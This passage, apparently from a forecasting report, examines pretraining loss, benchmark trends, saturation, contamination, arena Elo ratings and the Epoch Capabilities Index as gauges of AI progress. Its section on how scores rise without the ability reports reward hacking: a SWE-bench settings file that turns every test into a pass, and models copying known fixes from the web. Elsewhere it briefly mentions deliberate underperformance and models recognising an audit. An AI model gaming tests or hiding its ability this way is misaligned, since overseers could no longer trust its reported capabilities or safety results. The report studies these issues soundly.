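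The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of the measurement. The researcher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, which recent models' training has emphasised more. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, says an artefact is unlikely to explain the shape of the curve, but notes that OpenAI's held-out text is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort comparisons with GPT-4 but would not by itself produce a break in 2026.

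Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against Ord's objection. He measured loss on three collections of text (web pages, code and a miscellaneous set) for models whose parameters are public. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main finding hardly changed with the choice of collection. This makes the objection less likely to hold but doesn't rule it out, because he didn't test OpenAI's models.

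### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to limits on loss is that they would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. He compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网 gives the figures:

| Model | Loss on the developer's own test text | Index score |
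|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal in loss but 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. An agreement among developers to stop at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

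The ordering can also reverse among much newer models. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an index score of 175.8. Opus 5.5, released in September, had a higher loss, 0.243, but scored 177.4. The gap on the index is small and one pair is weak evidence, but it suggests the problem didn't end with the first reasoning models.

Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this effect using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts each model's index score from its release date and the loss of its base model, the version that has only been through pretraining. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would remain if loss stopped falling (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

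If that result carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still be useful, because a nine-month margin before a threshold would become 18 months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, especially to a world where reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the only ways left to improve. Developers would probably put more effort into both, which would reduce the slowdown.

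### Why the indices kept to their trend

Pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, but capability scores did not start rising faster, as Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR observed on 5 December. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break in trend at that time. Scores should have risen faster if lower loss means a more intelligent model. Techkoll reports the METR researchers' possible explanation, which they published as a research note with less review than METR's full reports.

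They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Loss doesn't measure this skill, but both indices reflect it because they let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill in some years and mostly from pretraining in others. For example, an index might rise by 14 points from better reasoning and 2 from pretraining in one year, then by 6 from reasoning and 10 from pretraining in the next. The index would gain 16 points in both years, but loss would hardly move in the first and would fall steeply in the second.

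The history of the indices fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that capability scores rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones, and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat when those models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, adds that OpenAI's index scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have been the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR's account is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require separate measurements of base models and of the benefit each model gets from longer reasoning. For now, forecasters should treat a change in either the loss trend or the capability trend as weak evidence of a change in the other.

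### Whose text to use

Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. OpenAI's latest released model has a loss of 0.761. The companies used different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others, so Anthropic's lower losses don't mean that its models are better.

Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1.25 per token. Both have a total loss of 250, so they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens gives both models the same loss, 0.25 per character. Ivanov adjusted his figures in a similar way so that they don't depend on the tokenizer.

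Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could easily create one test text for all the leading companies. The text would have to stay secret, since a model trained on it would score well without being more capable. OpenAI's private codebase meets that requirement but contains only code, which is relevant to cyberattacks and automated research. A threshold for biological weapons would need other material as well. Even on a varied text, the loss is an average, which could hide fast progress in one field.

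Until there is a shared text for measuring loss, outsiders can follow each company's trend but not rank the companies. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Including its strongest internal model, at 0.225, nearly doubles the fall, from 0.013 to 0.025. A forecast should therefore specify whether it counts unreleased models.

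### Gaming a limit

Developers usually want loss to be low, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to make it look high. Kaplan's second objection is that they could do this while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't buy pretraining loss and developers wouldn't lose business if it got worse. 凤凰网 lists several of his examples. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate near the end of training, add other training goals, or replace next-token prediction with another method such as text diffusion. The loss would look worse, but the model could be just as capable after reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that to lower an index score, a company would have to make its product worse or cheat deliberately, which auditors could detect more easily.

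Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a developer trained a model to give certain tokens a thousandth of their usual probability. If those tokens made up 1% of the test text, the loss would rise by about 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 0.07. An increase from 0.76 to 0.83 would hide more than five months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace.

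Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether a better predictor is hidden inside it. But Larsen and colleagues expect some cases to be unclear, because a company might have honest reasons to change its tokens or its training goal. They want an outside body to judge compliance, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify one.

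### Moving effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would encourage a riskier way of building AI. A company that couldn't improve its base model would apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller one. It could even move ordinary next-token training into this later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards. If a reward is flawed, intense training can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task properly. Kaplan connects some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also thinks stronger base models learn more general lessons from alignment training. 凤凰网 reports his evidence from four models that went through the same later training. In an automated audit, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour,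 Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, in order from the smallest base model to the largest.

Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so part of its good score could come from recognising the audit. Four models from one company also can't establish that the size of the base model caused the difference.

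There is also a safety argument for limiting pretraining. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so human overseers and monitoring software have less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding, and also accepts that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But he argues that pretraining would also improve the AI models used as monitors, and he thinks restricting pretraining alone is riskier. How the two risks compare is still unknown. Companies could test this by giving base models of different strengths the same amount of reinforcement learning, and then varying that amount for a single base model.

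Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods to build a stronger model. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, progress could catch up quickly, and leaked methods could help other developers in the meantime. The group finds it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Even so, it supports a limit on loss as one part of a wider agreement because even a delay would be useful.

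Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, including an index of general capability and tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company might wait some days before using a new model for its own capabilities research. Pachocki had also written of "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan differ mainly over how much should depend on loss.

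### Setting a trigger in units of loss

Loss can't be divided like a time horizon, because it has a floor above zero and nobody knows where the floor is. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his own proposal. It makes saturation hard to foresee, although OpenAI's latest models still differ clearly. To set a trigger, a planner adds the fall expected during the lead time to the limit:

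trigger loss = limit + yearly fall × lead time in years

Suppose that developers agreed on a limit of 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, and needed nine months to prepare. At the pace since February 2026, the trigger for starting preparation would be about 0.82, and GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, is well past it. At the earlier pace, the trigger would be about 0.72, which even OpenAI's unreleased model has not reached. Whether preparation is already overdue depends on whether the fast progress of 2026 continues. A planner who can't tell whether it will should use the faster pace if being late would do much more harm than starting early.

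## Forecasting scores on a single benchmark

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. A benchmark tests the finished model, on tasks that can be closer to the ability a safety threshold describes. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the contestant exploits a flaw to reach hidden text.

Forecasts of a benchmark score are easy to settle, because anyone with the tasks and the marking rule can repeat the measurement. Some organisations also publish dated scores, such as ARC Prize's *Results*, a public table for the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. If someone predicts that a model will pass 50% by the end of September, readers can look up the answer there.

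The score does carry some chance error. For a test of *n* tasks and a score of *s*:

standard error = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

The standard error of a 50% score is about 8 percentage points on Cybench, which has 40 tasks, and less than 2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. A 5-point gap between two models on Cybench is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

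### Extending a score that can't pass 100%

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in six months. A straight line adds 10 points every six months, so it reaches 90% after another 42 months and soon passes 100%. A logistic curve instead adds a constant amount to the logarithm of the odds:

log odds = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

The log odds are −2.20 at 10% and −1.39 at 20%, a gain of 0.81. At 90% they are 2.20, a further gain of 3.58. Dividing 3.58 by 0.81 gives 4.4 periods of six months, or about 27 months.

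| Months from now | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 30% | 36% |
| 12 | 40% | 56% |
| 18 | 50% | 74% |
| 24 | 60% | 86% |
| 30 | 70% | 94% |

Small errors in the early scores change the forecast a lot. On a 100-question test, a score of 20% has a standard error of 4 points. The logistic curve would reach 90% in about 19 months if the second score were 24%, and in about 43 months if it were 16%.

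Forecasters often can't tell from past data which curve to use. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of curve to the best scores on five benchmarks up to December 2025. A logistic curve fitted best for the general-knowledge exam MMLU and the science test GPQA Diamond, with ceilings of 94% and 92%. A straight line fitted best for two mathematics tests. A different S-shaped curve fitted best for the coding test HumanEval, but its ceiling was 104%, which no model can reach. Each fit had only seven to ten data points, and on MMLU the three curves performed almost equally well. Costa considers the logistic curve a natural choice for bounded scores but not the only correct one. A careful forecaster would try several curves and report the range of dates.

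### Ceilings, guesses and uneven questions

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. With that ceiling, the logistic forecast above would reach 90% after 34 months instead of 27. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, 7 points above random guessing, which is about as well as someone would do if they knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest.

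Designers also rarely space their questions evenly in difficulty. On a test with 50 easy questions and 50 that are six points harder on the ability scale from the earlier logistic example, a two-point gain in ability can raise a model's score from 13% to 37% as it masters the easy half. When the model's ability is midway between the two difficulty levels, the same gain raises its score only from 45% to 55%, an apparent slowdown that comes from the choice of questions. Human difficulty ratings don't fully solve this problem. Cybench grades its challenges by how quickly people solved them in competitions, but the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that some models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

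Many designers deliberately choose tasks that current models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing new benchmarks so that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10%. Selecting failed tasks leaves room for improvement, but it can make the first scores misleadingly low. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, and the designer keeps the 500 or so that it fails on its first attempt. Its starting score is zero, but on a second attempt it would solve about half of them without having improved.

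Chance plays a large part in real results. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models on 642 coding tasks, each with three sets of tools. After they accounted for the task, the model and the tools, 65% of the variation in success remained. Forecasters should therefore start a trend with models that the designer didn't use to select the tasks.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

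As models improve, they first master the easy questions, which then stop separating one model from another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that a high score can become less informative in this way even though the marking is correct. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

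saturation index = *e*^(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 1 means the leading models are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation, an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

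The figure of nearly half depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, to stop very large tests from dominating. For a test of 500 questions on which the top model scores 90% and the fifth-ranked model 85%, their method gives an index of 0.77, while using the full number would give 0.003. When they tried the full number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. They also found that larger tests saturate less, but this follows partly from the formula, which still gives larger tests a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

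Individual benchmarks now stay useful for less time than they used to. The best MMLU score took about three years to rise from 44% to 86%. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that in March 2026 people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup suited to OpenAI's models.

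A forecaster who had seen the first two OpenAI scores and expected another gain of 7 points would have predicted 15% for the next model. Repeating the gain in log odds would have given 62%. That forecast is so close to the standard result partly by luck, since it rests on two data points. But the example shows why a score below 10% is little reassurance about the next model.

Scores on cyber tests have risen at very different speeds. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a rise from roughly 10% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks over two years, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). If scores follow a logistic curve, which is symmetric around 50%, they would take another two years to reach 90%. On ExploitBench, by contrast, the software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*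 announcement acknowledges that the model reached the test's ceiling.

OpenAI also judged that Astra had met its Critical cyber threshold. ExploitBench therefore stopped distinguishing between stronger models just as the most important cyber decision arose. On ExploitGym, a harder test, Sol scored 30.3% and Astra scored 42.4%, so higher scores were still possible. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found similar differences in difficulty between benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Developers can run a harder test alongside the current one so that they already have a trend to extend when the easier test saturates.

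### How scores rise without the ability

A score can also rise because the model has seen the answers in training. The SWE-bench family of coding tests, for example, uses real problems that programmers have already fixed in public software. The model gets the software as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. But the problem and its fix may still be on the web, where developers collect training data, and a model trained on them can recall a solution instead of working one out.

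Removing exact copies of the test questions only partly solves this, because developers can still train on close variants or on many exercises in the same format. The model may then improve much more on the benchmark than on the wider work it represents. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation for a fixed format contributes to saturation even without leaked answers, though they can't establish the cause from their data.

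A model can also cheat during the test, which researchers call reward hacking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a weakness in SWE-bench that lets a model add a settings file to its solution. The file changes each test's reported result to a pass, whether or not the software works.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding company Cursor, measured a simpler kind of cheating. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web. When Jain blocked most internet access and removed the software's edit history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop was only about a quarter of the share of tasks with copied fixes, so the model could apparently solve many of those tasks without copying.

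Cheating can distort a forecast more than a single score, because newer models cheated more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, the score rose by 14.8 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 under ordinary conditions but by only 6.0 points under strict ones. A forecaster who extrapolated from the ordinary scores would have mistaken more copying for an improvement in programming. Cursor has an interest in the results because it sells a competing model, but that model's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by 20.7 points, even more than Opus's.

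Developers can also change a score by changing the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. The effect varies between tests. Dan and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved coding scores by less than 2 points for two models and by 7.5 points for a third.

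The score also depends on the spending limit. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench with a cost cap of $0.80 and 86.3% with a cap of $2.10. A forecast therefore has to specify the scaffold and budget in advance, and a safety forecast should use settings at least as good as those an attacker could obtain.

### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to try to fix an earlier benchmark's faults. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, such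 as hidden tests that required a function name the instructions never mentioned.

Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is more than three times as large in log odds when measured against that ceiling instead of 100%.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month rise in scores. That rise could therefore reflect rapid progress close to an unknown maximum score, or mostly better recall of the tasks.

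OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July. It estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. In the LessWrong thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a commenter who audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. The estimates measure slightly different things, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

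Dan and colleagues went further and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of them because of faults in the grading software. Engineers checked each rewritten instruction by solving the task from the new text alone. The team also blocked internet access and graded every solution in a fresh copy of the software. These changes addressed both the faulty tests that had lowered scores and the copying that had raised them. Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, which left the benchmark almost no room to measure further improvement in the best models.

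### Ruling a danger out

A benchmark can still be the right unit when a decision-maker wants to rule out a danger. If a model clearly lacks a skill that an attack requires, it can't carry out the attack. A model with that skill may still lack others the attack requires.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would fail the test only 2% of the time, while a harmless one would fail half the time. A failure would then reduce the chance of danger to 1%, while a pass would raise it only to 33%. The decision-maker in the earlier example, who acts at any probability above 5%, could go ahead after a failure but would need precautions and further tests after a pass.

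This reasoning depends on testers drawing out the model's full ability. If a poor scaffold, a small budget or deliberate underperformance made dangerous models fail 30% of the time, a model that failed would still have a 13% chance of being dangerous. Broken tasks would have a similar effect, since even a capable model fails them. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the safety case for a model.

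The number of attempts at each task also matters. A model that fails 40 similar tasks, with one attempt at each, could still have a success rate of up to about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* allowed for this by giving each model ten attempts at every Cybench challenge. CWM solved 10 of the 40 challenges, and three comparison models solved between 7 and 11. The report treats these low scores as evidence of limited cyber ability.

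Cybench can no longer rule out danger in the strongest models. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* reported a score of 94.0% for GPT-5.5. A high score does not establish the most serious danger either, because OpenAI rated even the later GPT-5.6 Sol at High, below Critical. The Critical threshold involves many well-protected real systems, whereas Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges are self-contained exercises with known solutions. Ordinary programming benchmarks also differ from real work. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites a METR note titled "Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main", meaning that the software's maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests.

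A test that the best models have saturated can still screen weaker ones, a use *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls a coarse filter. For frontier models, the useful forecast is when one will first score too high for the test to rule out the danger. After that, developers need slower and more expensive evidence, such as uplift studies, so they have to start preparing those studies before a model reaches that score.

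## Forecasting Elo ratings and combined capability indices

A forecast about a single benchmark stops being useful once models reach near the maximum score. Elo ratings and capability indices have no maximum, so a forecaster can follow the same trend for years. But they only measure how a model compares with other models.

### From ratings to win rates

If models A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the Elo formula is:

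chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

| A's advantage | Odds that A wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 100 points | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 points | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Every 100 points multiplies the odds by the same 1.8, whoever the opponent is.

Chess organisations update ratings after games because players improve. A released model should stay the same, so arenas can instead analyse all the votes together with a method called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a strength *s*:

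chance that A wins = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Each model's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. If model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, A should be rated 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

The constant added to every Elo rating is arbitrary, so a forecast that the best model will reach 1600 could come true just because the site's operators changed the constant. Predicting a win rate against a named model is safer.

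### What arena voters reward

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, publishes an overall ranking and separate rankings for different kinds of work. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported the overall ranking for the week to 6 September. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505. The top ten models were within about 15 points of each other, so the leader should beat the tenth model in only about 52% of votes.

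The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) separates the same two Claude models much more clearly. Epoch AI put Opus 4.6 at 155 and Fable 5 at 162.5, a gap of about six months of progress at the recent pace. Yet even on Arena's coding board, Fable 5 was one point behind Opus 4.6. Voters may be asking questions that both models answer well, or may be unable to tell which answer is right. Either would push win rates towards 50%, so an arena can stop distinguishing between strong models even though its ratings have no ceiling.

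Voters also respond to style. If people chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always wrote the longer answer would gain 35 points, more than the gap between first and 22nd place that week. In 2024 the site's operators introduced "style control", which adds the length and formatting of answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation and estimates how people would vote if these were the same for both answers. Flattery and a confident tone are harder to correct for because they are harder to measure.

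Developers can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each received roughly 1,200 votes, enough for a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

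Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Training on such data can greatly improve a model's results on arena-style questions. The site's operators replied that developers who submit fewer models for testing are not treated unfairly.

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to AI developers, so it earns money from the kind of company it ranks. It has also added an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions that nobody requested or falsely claim to have finished a task.

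An arena rating is a weak measure of ability for a safety forecast, though it may help predict which model people will prefer to use. A forecaster who uses it should check that the rated model is the one the developer released, and wait until any "preliminary" label is removed.

### Stitching benchmarks together

A capability index uses the same mathematics as Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Ho and colleagues apply the earlier logistic formula to every pair of model and benchmark, giving each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, α. Setting α to 0.0058 and replacing the difficulty with an opponent's rating gives the Elo formula. The approach comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question because developers often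 don't publish results for individual questions.

Models that have taken more than one benchmark let us compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one. An older model scores 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard test, which puts it 1.5 points above the easy test's difficulty and 1.5 points below the hard test's. The hard test must therefore be 3 points harder. A newer model has taken only the hard test and scores 62%, which puts it 0.5 points above that test's difficulty and 3.5 points above the easy test's. It would score about 97% on the easy test.

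Real results don't fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all 1,324 scores in their data, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer scores because these provide few links. They also had to fix the scale, so they gave WinoGrande, a language test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

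These links keep an index usable after some of its benchmarks become too easy. WinoGrande can no longer separate the best models, but its old results still place early models on the scale. Those models help to place harder tests, which in turn place later models. The trend doesn't depend much on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly removed random groups of benchmarks, the median gain was 0.54 points a year, almost the same as with the full set.

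### The ECI trend

The ECI applies this method to new results as they arrive. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of the models that held the record at release, using data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
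| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly matched. The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

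Old scores can change when new results arrive, because Epoch AI recalculates every model's score together. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 in the September data and 155.6 in another Epoch AI dataset. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress. Scores can differ even more between versions of the index. Anthropic's version gives Opus 5.5 a score of 177.4, higher than any score on Epoch AI's. A forecast should therefore specify which version of the index and which data release will settle it.

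### What an index inherits from its benchmarks

Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them but doesn't remove faults that many share. Developers may train models to do well on popular tests or publish only their best results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but not the effect of training for the tests.

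Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train for particular benchmarks by comparing benchmarks that AI companies had publicly cited with ones they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the cited benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, and public citation is only a rough sign that developers trained for a benchmark. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers train for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leading models than they are.

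Safeguards can lower a model's score. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused requests its safeguards flagged, and testers could either count the refusal as a failure or send the task to the older Opus 4.8. In one company's index, Opus replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks. If refusals are concentrated in biology or cybersecurity, the score would understate the abilities that safety thresholds cover.

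A single number also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

The index for a field uses the same scale as the general index. Astra's 164 means it does as well on software tests as a typical model with an overall score of 164. Epoch AI also publishes a cyber index, which includes many tests that the general index leaves out. It is a better starting point for a cyber threshold.

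A record score doesn't show that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

### How past forecasts did

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to predict benchmark scores. They extended the trend in the best models' arena ratings, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a score. They had first compared six forecasting methods on the past results of 38 models. In February 2025 they forecast scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI later audited. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems and that agents with little elicitation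 would solve 54%.

The best score in early 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% for the best agents looks about six points too high. But OpenAI's audit suggested that a model without inside knowledge could solve at most about 84% of the tasks. If the forecast had been for 87% of those solvable tasks, it would have equaled 73% of the whole test, a score the best models had already passed in 2025. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for models using more computing power to answer. Because the benchmark is so faulty, the result is weak evidence about how well Elo works as a predictor.

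The same method would have trouble now. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 have nearly equal arena ratings, so the method would predict nearly equal scores for them on any agent benchmark.

Forecasts of the ECI are easier to check. From its September data, Epoch AI projected a record score of 165.3 for 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra was released. Astra first scored 166. For 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the projection was about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. Recalculation of the scores could explain part of the difference, because Astra's score also rose by 3 points in the meantime.

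Forecasts made just before the reasoning models appeared did worse. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The error looks larger in the newer ECI data. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to August 2025 gives about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. At the pace since then, 12 points is about ten months of progress. Using an index can give forecasters a longer and steadier trend, but they can't anticipate a new training method by extending it.

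### Evidence that progress accelerated

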